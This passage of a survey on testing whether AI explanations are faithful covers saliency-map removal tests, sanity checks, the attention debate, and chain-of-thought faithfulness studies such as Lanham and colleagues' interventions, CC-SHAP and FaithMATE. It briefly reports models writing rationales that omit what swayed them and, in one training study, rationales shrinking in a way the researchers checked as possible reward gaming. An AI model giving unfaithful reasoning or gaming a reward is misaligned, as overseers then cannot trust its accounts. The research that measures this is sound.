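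Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Applying a Gaussian blur to finished saliency maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. The blur used neither the picture nor the network. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, it could not add information about the network, so it should not have improved a score for faithfulness.

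The likely cause is the shape of the removed area, since blurring a map makes the removed pixels clump together. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network, but scattered pixels are much easier to guess from their neighbours than a large rectangle is.

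Their simplest counterexample has two pixels. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. An accurate map marks whichever pixel the model uses, so it marks the first for some models and the second for others. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the information that determines the label. ROAR measures how much useful information is lost from the data when the marked pixels are removed, whether or not the model used that information.

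This weakens the case for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the winners in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. The researchers noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. The shape of the removed area may therefore explain some of the winners' advantage, as well as some of the poor results of plain gradients.

### Removing words

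Removal tests work for text too, because a program can delete the highlighted words or keep only those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) built two such measures into *ERASER*, a benchmark that collects language datasets with human-marked highlights. If $x$ is the full input, $h$ the highlight and $y$ the model's answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } h),$$

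$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid h).$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the highlight is "extraordinarily horrendous". The probability is 0.35 without those two words and 0.80 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.35 = 0.55$, and sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10$. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depended on the words, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, which means the words were nearly enough by themselves.

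Both measures can mislead. If the review also contains "dreadful", the model may stay confident without the highlighted words, which makes comprehensiveness low even if the highlight is right. Two words alone are also an unusual input for a model trained on whole reviews. Highlighting the entire review gives a seemingly excellent sufficiency of exactly zero without explaining the decision, so a fair comparison has to control how many words each method can mark.

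### The dispute over attention weights

Language researchers could also highlight words using attention weights, which seemed simpler. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this use in *Attention is not Explanation*. In the recurrent networks they tested, the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights for the same text that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

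Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the network as it was, so the alternative weights did not belong to any trained model. A second possible explanation also does not make the first one false. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to use different weights, the result depended on the dataset. On some, equal weights for every word worked just as well, so attention could explain little. On others, the normally learned weights carried useful information that the alternatives lacked.

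The dispute is partly about whether a decision can have more than one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace's argument works only if there is just one, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that there may be several. Neither side showed that a large attention weight is enough to identify the words that determined the answer.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) left the picture intact and changed the model. A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In their first check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working down, and redrew the map after each step. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained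 network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps kept much of their appearance after the upper layers were randomised. These maps looked rather like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients were harder to judge because they multiply the gradients by the difference between the picture and a baseline, so the outline of the object can remain visible even if the gradients are meaningless.

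Guided backpropagation's failure fits the earlier research showing that the method partly reconstructs the input picture. This failure also casts doubt on Guided Grad-CAM's narrow lead over Grad-CAM in correlation with occlusion maps.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned how far the checks can support a ranking, arguing that the task affects the result. If a picture contains one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both respond to it, so a good method may produce similar maps for both. On tasks they designed to avoid this, some of the original conclusions did not hold.

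Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two more objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and feature maps that respond strongly there are likely to keep influencing the output strongly, so some similarity between the heat maps is to be expected. Heat maps of pure noise can also score very well, because they look different every time.

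The checks are best used to reject methods. A map that barely changes when the network is randomised provides little information about what the network learned. But passing is only weak evidence in a method's favour. Grad-CAM passed, and it can still highlight places that added nothing to the class score.

### Do the rankings hold on newer networks?

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven vision transformers of various designs, using the same 1,000 pictures. The methods' rankings differed between networks. In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between networks was only 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one version of EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the object's box for 98% of pictures on ResNet-50 but 55% on that EfficientViT, below the 61% for random points.

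Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation to measure faithfulness, which the pointing game does not measure. The program picks a random set of pixels, adds up their importance scores, changes the pixels and measures the effect on the output. It does this 20 times per picture and correlates the sums with the effects. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent differences between the methods across the eight networks (p = 0.57).

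The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of a picture's 50,176, and changing so few scattered pixels will seldom affect the output much. Correlations each calculated from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would also have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed standard deviation for single pictures was 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, although 224 is the default in the software they used. A second measure of faithfulness separated the methods slightly better, but Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on a transformer called MaxViT.

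Results can depend on the implementation, even when a paper would call the method by the same name. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when the picture changes slightly. On a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 on this measure with one implementation and 0.27, about a seventh as much, with another that read from a different place in the network.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

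Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied how the replacement for removed image patches affects the deletion test. They trained a vision transformer on 792 breast MRI scans to classify them as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested the maps on 116 scans. They filled the removed patches with black, white, or the lowest intensity found in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the removed patches so that it doesn't have to process a strange-looking replacement.

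The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with their gradients for the chosen class.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
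| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps were hardly better than a random order, because the damage itself confused the model so quickly that the order of removal made little difference. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random removal. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with every filling. This does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which covers only networks with a particular ending.

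In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM were the top two methods with every filling, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The filling changed how clearly the test separated good maps from random ones. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. The choice of curve also mattered a little. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did best on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while gradient attention rollout did best over the first 30% of the deletion curve (0.110 against 0.117).

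The two leading methods scored equally but produced noticeably different maps on scans without a lesion. The study also used only one model, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a poor model, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

### Asking why one label and not another

An ordinary deletion test measures the evidence for one label. A user may want to know why the network chose "sports car" and not "convertible", and wheels are then irrelevant because both have them. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, designed four removal tests for questions about a rival label or a group of labels, such as all cars. For the sports car, the program removes the pixels that the map marks as distinguishing it from a convertible. If $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top share $\alpha$ of these pixels, the score is the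 area under the curve of

$$p(\text{convertible} \mid x_\alpha) - p(\text{sports car} \mid x_\alpha)$$

as $\alpha$ rises from 10% to 90%. A high score means that removing the marked pixels shifted the network towards the rival.

Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and network type on four networks and three datasets. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which three of them had helped to develop, came first on all four new tests. The order of the other methods varied by test. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 on the rival-label test, slightly ahead of Score-CAM's 22.1, while integrated gradients came last with 13.5. On ordinary deletion, Score-CAM was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, and SHAP came last.

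They report that trends stayed the same when they filled the removed areas with blur, noise or other substitutes instead of black pixels. The leading methods also hardly changed in the breast MRI study, although its results seem to contradict this finding. The studies disagree more clearly about Grad-CAM on vision transformers. It was one of the two best methods on the breast scans but came last of five in Elisha and colleagues' comparison. The models, pictures and rival methods all differed, and the two teams may also have used different versions of Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues counted more than 100 plausible versions for one transformer, so neither result settles how well Grad-CAM in general works on such networks.

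### Pixels and words behave differently

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, asked people to guess a text's label from its most important words. They applied seven saliency methods to BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news items by topic. Workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original positions, with dots replacing the rest. Five workers judged each case, and the answer was decided by majority vote. Half of the 800 workers saw texts that the model had classified correctly, and the other half saw texts it had misclassified.

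On the correctly classified texts, integrated gradients did best, with an overall score of 82.3% for reviews and 82.0% for news. Random words scored 42.9% and 64.1%. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of the text, scored slightly below random on both. But in an earlier study of film reviews that Lu and colleagues cite, LIME had the best comprehensiveness (0.32) and sufficiency (0.06) of the methods compared. The experiments had different settings, but such results can also differ because the words that change a model's output most may not be the words from which a person can guess the label.

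Showing people more words sometimes made them worse at guessing. Workers correctly identified one review as negative from its top 5 and top 10 words, but not from its top 20, 30 or 40. Lu and colleagues, who call this a "flip", think added words such as "well" misled the workers. Flips occurred for 28 of 100 reviews and 15 of 100 news items with integrated gradients, and for 54 reviews and 23 news items with LIME.

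They argue that flips are rare with images because one pixel means almost nothing, whereas one word can reverse the meaning of a text. Once a person has recognised a cat from a few highlighted patches, revealing more of the cat is unlikely to change their answer. A picture that contains both a cat and a dog is one exception. The argument is plausible, but the experiment measured flips only in text, so the claim about images rests on reasoning and an example. Some of the flips in text may also be noise, since a few careless votes at any of the five lengths could produce one. Randomly chosen words produced flips in 42 reviews.

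The scores fell sharply for misclassified texts, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems because workers got credit for guessing the correct label rather than the model's. A faithful highlight of a word that misled the model would therefore lower the score.

### Why a written rationale cannot take a removal test

A removal test needs a list of input parts to delete. A saliency map or a highlight provides one, but a free-text rationale doesn't have to name any part of the input. The rationale for the hamburger question relies on a fact that the question doesn't state, so a program has nothing to delete. The same problem arises when a rationale cites the absence of clouds in a clear blue sky.

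A researcher could convert a rationale into a highlight by marking the input words it mentions, but the result would depend on the conversion and ignore what the rationale claims about those words. For example, the classifier relied only on the word "napping", while the rationale contrasted napping with bowling. Deleting "napping" and the words about bowling would lower the probability of "contradiction", so the rationale would seem faithful even though the classifier never received the sentence about bowling as input.

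## Testing whether a written rationale reflects the model

A free-text rationale doesn't mark parts of the input that a program could delete, so language researchers test its faithfulness with other changes. They have added noise to the whole input, inserted single words, damaged the reasoning text and altered the model's parameters, then checked whether the answer and the rationale responded as they would if the rationale were faithful. None of these tests needs a human-written rationale for comparison.

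### Noise and masked words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5 models that write an answer and then a rationale. If the two are connected inside the model, whatever disrupts one should also disrupt the other. They call this connection "association" and stress that it is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it.

Their noise test adds random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words inside the model. They increase the noise and measure how often the answer changes and how useful the rationale remains. Usefulness is the accuracy of a model given the question and the rationale, minus the accuracy of a model given only the question. A T5 model would fail the test if its rationales stayed useful when most of its answers had changed, or if they lost their usefulness while its answers stayed the same.

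Neither happened. For the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a valid reason up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell fastest between 15 and 20, and usefulness was lowest at 20.

This is weak evidence of a connection, because noise at that level turns all of the model's output into gibberish, so even two unrelated skills in the same network would probably break down at about the same point. The measure of usefulness is also awkward, because the generated rationales lowered accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 by 6.2 points even without noise. The test therefore measures how much worse an already negative score gets.

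For their other test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the input words that mattered most to the answer, and separately those that mattered most to the rationale. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words and retrained the model, as in ROAR. Masking the words that mattered to the answer harmed the rationales more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered to the rationale harmed the answers. Passing this test shows that the answer and the rationale depend on some of the same words. This is easy to achieve on a short question, where almost any sensible answer and reason would depend on words like "hamburger" and "friends". Both tests give averages over a dataset, so they cannot identify which rationales are unfaithful.

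### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, devised a test for individual rationales. If inserting a word changes the model's answer, the rationale for the new answer should mention that word. One of their examples uses the CoS-E question "Where can books be read?", with the options "shelf", "table" and "backpack":

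1. The model answers "table" and explains that books are usually read on a table.
2. A second model, the editor, proposes insertions meant to produce a different answer. One of them gives "Where outside can books be read?"
3. The model now answers "backpack", so the insertion has changed the answer.
4. The new rationale is "books are usually stored in backpacks". It doesn't mention "outside", so it fails.

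The verdict seems fair here. Books were just as likely to be in backpacks before the insertion, so the rationale cannot explain why the answer changed. A rationale such as "people carry books outside in backpacks" would have passed, but this would show only that it included a word that affected the answer to the altered question. It would not show that the word affected the answer in the way described, and the original rationale about tables would remain untested. A rationale that copied the whole question would always pass, because it would include any inserted word.

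The editor is another T5 model, trained to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. It tries four insertions at each of four random positions. Atanasova and colleagues also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. An input counts as a failure if the search finds at least one insertion that changes the answer but doesn't appear in the rationale, so a longer search would find more failures.

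Atanasova and colleagues tested four T5 setups, using one model or two, with or without giving the rationale writer the answer. Using both kinds of insertion, they found failures for 31% to 37% of inputs on e-SNLI, 49% to 59% on CoS-E, and 43% to 52% on ComVE, where the model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense. No setup was consistently the most faithful. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

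The researchers note two caveats about judging single rationales. An inserted word may shift the model's focus to other words, which then determine the answer. The researchers assume this is rare but did not test it. A rationale can also omit the inserted word and still name other factors that did affect the answer.

Some insertions change the answer for no reason that a person would give. In one example, the first sentence described two women having drinks at a bar and the second described three women at a bar. The model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. When the editor changed the second sentence to "Three women are together at a bar", the model switched to "entailment" and gave the explanation "Two women are three women." To pass the test, the explanation would have had to cite the word "together" as the reason. A model that learned to write rationales from people's arguments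 for correct answers has seen no examples that attribute an answer to an irrelevant word.

Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the rationales, much as the sufficiency measure for highlights keeps only the highlighted words. In one case, the model had labelled a pair of sentences "neutral" with the rationale "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then paired "People are talking" with "They are having a chat", and the model labelled this new pair "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. They found such failures for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI test inputs and 23% to 40% of ComVE inputs. The e-SNLI figure is low partly because they could convert fewer than half of the rationales into new pairs, and they found no way to convert those in CoS-E.

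Researchers have extended counterfactual edits to pictures. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a method that uses image-editing models to change one object or attribute in a picture while leaving the rest unchanged. The method then checks whether the vision-language model's behaviour is consistent with its written explanation.

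### Cutting short and corrupting a chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can damage it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and intervened in four ways:

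- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer no longer changes after the second sentence, the later sentences did not produce it.
- They had a model put a mistake into one sentence, and then let the original model continue from there. If the final answer changes, the model was using the text.
- They had a model paraphrase the opening sentences. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
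- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy improves over answering directly, the model benefits from the extra computation and not only from what the reasoning says.

One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the right figure, so the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

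The table shows six of the eight tasks. The last two columns summarise how often the answer changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupted it at different points. Zero means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting short | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
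| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without any. Relying on it did not always help much. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy and dots did not improve it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation seems to explain the gains from reasoning in this model.

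If the answer changes after a mistake is inserted into the rationale, this shows that the model used the text, but not that the text describes everything the model did. An unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. For an easy science question, the text might correctly describe how the model reached an answer it would have given anyway.

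They found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They attribute this to more capable models often being able to answer without written reasoning. These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are of historical interest, but researchers still use the tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same four interventions across languages and argues that chains of thought are more faithful in languages with fewer resources. That would fit the idea that models rely on written reasoning when they cannot answer without it.

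Dhaini and colleagues used a related test in their study of worked examples. A model edits a rationale as little as possible to make it support a different answer. The model being tested then answers the question from the edited rationale, with "unknown" also allowed. If its answer changes to match the edit, the rationale contains a reason the model can use. This does not show that the same reason produced the original answer, which may have had another basis.

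### The self-consistency objection

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent with each other. They don't examine the computation that led to the answer, which is what faithfulness concerns.

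Parcalabescu and Frank argue that different internal processes can produce the same outputs. A model might use one set of parameters to choose "backpack" and a separate set to write about carrying food on a hike. If it had learned to do both well, its answers and rationales could agree under every edit a researcher tried. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests "self-consistency tests". They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and say it is all that researchers can currently measure.

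They also compared eight existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Results for a single model could vary widely between tests. On e-SNLI, for example, the tests counted between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2-7B's rationales as faithful.

A test score can be meaningless when a model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. On e-SNLI, GPT-2, the weakest model, gave the same answer even when the researchers damaged its reasoning. It therefore scored 0% on early answering, added mistakes and dots, where the answer should change, and 100% on paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same.

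When tests give conflicting results, a paper that reports only one of them has not shown how faithful a model's rationales are in general. The conflict does not prove the objection, though, since tests of different aspects of faithfulness would also give conflicting results.

### CC-SHAP: using input scores to judge a sentence

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the rationale. It does this with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. To find the Shapley value of a word, a program masks different combinations of the other words and measures how much adding this word changes the model's output. For input word $j$ among $N$ words,

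$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other words and $v(S)$ is the probability of the output token when the model receives only the words in $S$. The number of sets doubles with every extra word, so in practice the program samples some of them.

A rationale consists of many tokens, and each has its own Shapley values. The program divides the values for output token $t$ by the sum of their absolute sizes, then averages over the $T$ tokens of the output:

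$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t.$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $C(P)$, and one for the rationale, $C(E)$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{C(P)\cdot C(E)}{\lVert C(P)\rVert\,\lVert C(E)\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

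Suppose only three words of the hamburger question matter. "Hamburger", "friends" and "trying" contribute 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the rationale. The answer depends mostly on "friends", while the rationale depends mostly on "hamburger". CC-SHAP is about 0.68.

Each list of contributions is a saliency map over the input words, so CC-SHAP uses saliency maps to judge written rationales. Nobody has to decide whether a rationale "mentions" something, and the method works for post-hoc rationales as well as chains of thought. But like removal tests, it depends on how the model handles inputs with missing words.

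CC-SHAP also doesn't evaluate the content of the rationale, only which input words the model used to write it. Suppose a model chooses "contradiction" because of "napping" and then writes that napping and bowling are the same activity. The score could be high if "napping" contributed most to both the label and the rationale, even though the rationale gives a false reason.

Most CC-SHAP scores in the comparison were close to zero. On e-SNLI, the post-hoc rationales of Mistral-7B scored −0.08 and those of its instruction-tuned version 0.18. Models tuned for chat generally scored higher than their base versions, except in the Falcon family, and model size made no clear difference. GPT-2 had the highest score for chains of thought on ComVE, 0.35, although it chose correctly between two options only 49% of the time. Because CC-SHAP relates a model's outputs to how the model uses its input, Parcalabescu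 and Frank call it a step toward a test of faithfulness, but they do not claim that it is one.

They later applied the measure to three vision-language models and found them less self-consistent than text-only models. The image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, and the difference was larger for chains of thought. A vision-language model may therefore justify an answer by describing the picture in detail, even when the answer depended much more on the wording of the question.

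### Replies to the objection

The objection weakens the evidence from passing the test more than the evidence from failing it. If self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, a model whose rationales contradict its behaviour has failed a fair test, regardless of its internal workings. Atanasova and colleagues defend their test on similar grounds. They consider it important for the rationale to point to the word because the model changed its answer when the word appeared.

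Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether failing such a test clearly shows that a rationale is unfaithful. They argue that a short text must compress a computation spread across a whole network, so it will always leave something out, and an omission may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. Their argument is about tests that plant a hint to the answer, but it applies equally to the missing word "outside". It is less convincing when a rationale omits the one factor that changed the answer and offers another in its place.

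Another reply is to check the faithfulness measures on cases where researchers know which rationale is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this, with four tasks. It uses model editing, which changes selected knowledge in a model, to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful rationales. A good measure should give the faithful one the higher score. The benchmark tests measures based on counterfactual edits and damaged chains of thought, as well as Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP.

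Researchers can also test a reasoning step by adjusting the model's parameters to suppress the knowledge in that step, while trying to leave its other behaviour unchanged. The model then answers the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the knowledge in that step mattered. This unlearning test, which Zaman and Srivastava describe, answers part of the objection because it connects a sentence to the model's parameters. However, it only examines knowledge stated in the rationale, so it misses other influences. It is also hard to use for mathematics, because suppressing a number or an operator may disrupt unrelated calculations.

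### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

If all these tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a framework called FaithMATE. The paper is also a chapter of Sun's University of Copenhagen thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

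FaithMATE samples several chains of thought for each question and scores them with one measure. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain, through supervised fine-tuning, or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, through direct preference optimisation. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. After training, they scored each model on all six measures: Lanham and colleagues' four interventions, CC-SHAP and the unlearning test. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

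Among the four interventions on the text, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Both rates are above half, but four measures of the same thing should improve together far more often. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on OpenBookQA after preference training. Higher scores are better, except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero.

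| Trained to improve | Early answering | Added mistakes | Dots | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled that score but moved the paraphrasing score further from zero. The same conflict appeared in 8 of 12 comparisons across models and datasets. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the answer should stay the same under paraphrasing but change under the other three interventions. The early answering score improved more from training on dots than from training on early answering itself, so the choice of measure alone does not explain the differences between rows.

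Training on these four interventions improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on unlearning improved the other measures, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. The success rates hardly support this. A better argument is that the gains from training on unlearning varied less in size. Training on unlearning achieved 83% of the gain from training directly on early answering, and 86% of the direct gain for dots. Training on dots achieved about 80% of the direct gain in unlearning on both datasets, but training on early answering achieved only 23% on LogiQA.

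The average gains were small, at 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.020 for preference training. Some of the improvement came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Before training, Qwen chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health but wrote that a spa's main benefit might not be health. Afterwards, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which the supplied fact linked to health. The new text justifies the answer better, but it doesn't show whether the model now reaches its answer that way. Sun, Wang and colleagues claim only that improvement on one of the six measures is poor evidence of improvement on all of them, not that any of the measures is valid.

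### Training a model to name what influenced it

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word-insertion test as a training target and changes it so that a rationale can't pass by mentioning everything. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The rationale should mention that word if the model's answer changes to "to take credit", and omit it if the answer stays the same.

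Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the rationale mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two over a dataset:

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \mathrm{Corr}(I, M).$$

If half the insertions are influential, and a model's rationales mention 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the score is 0.6. A model whose rationales mention every insertion gets no credit. During training, each rationale receives a reward of 1 if $I$ and $M$ match and 0 otherwise.

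Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and Social IQa, a dataset of questions about social situations. They trained separate versions of each model for random words and for opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They used ComVE and StrategyQA as the new datasets. All the rationales were post-hoc.

| Model | Insertion | Phi-CCT on familiar datasets, before and after training | Phi-CCT on new datasets, before and after training |
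|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets, but only the gains for opinions clearly remained on new datasets. With random words, the scores there stayed below 0.1, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

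Opinions may be easier because the model could learn to mention the teacher whenever it agrees with the teacher, without any knowledge of how it reached the answer. This shortcut would work because the inserted opinion always favours a wrong answer, so if the model's answer matches it, the opinion probably caused the change. Random words offer no such clue. In one example, the researchers changed an option to giving directions in a "tutorially organized fashion", and Qwen abandoned that option. Neither the original model nor either trained version mentioned "tutorially".

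Training on one kind of insertion, opinions or random words, transferred little to the other. Llama trained on opinions scored 0.178 with random words on familiar datasets, up from 0.048. The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to opinions, and presents it as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule from random words. But the paper's results table shows that Llama trained on random words reached only 0.057 with opinions, up from 0.038 before training.

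Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The trained models did not copy more of the question, but their rationales became shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion. A short rationale is less likely to mention something by accident, and it gives the reader less information.

Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential by testing each original model, and they did not update the labels as training changed the model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels. The researchers acknowledge this and propose recalculating the labels at every step. They also did not measure how training affected the accuracy of the answers.

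## Planting a misleading cue and checking whether the explanation reveals it

Researchers seldom know why a model produced an output, so they usually have nothing to check an explanation against. One solution is to plant a cue, which is a feature or hint meant to sway the model. If the cue does sway it, researchers know at least one thing that a faithful explanation should show.

Vision researchers usually plant the cue in the training pictures so that the network learns to rely on it, while language researchers usually put it in the prompt of a model that is already trained. This resembles counterfactual word insertion, except that the experimenters choose the cue in advance instead of searching for a word that changes the answer.

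### A bias that heat maps helped to find

Selvaraju and colleagues' classifier of doctors and nurses relied on a misleading cue that nobody had planted, but it illustrates what planted-cue tests are meant to capture. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures turned out to contain mostly male doctors and female nurses. Accuracy rose after the researchers corrected this imbalance. They kept the number of pictures per profession the same, so the gain did not come from extra data.

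The improvement fits what the maps showed, but the maps may not have been necessary. The classifier was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, so a list of its errors would have suggested the same bias. The researchers also interpreted the maps themselves and had a familiar stereotype to look for. Someone who didn't suspect a bias might not have seen a problem in a map that highlighted a face.

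### Do maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

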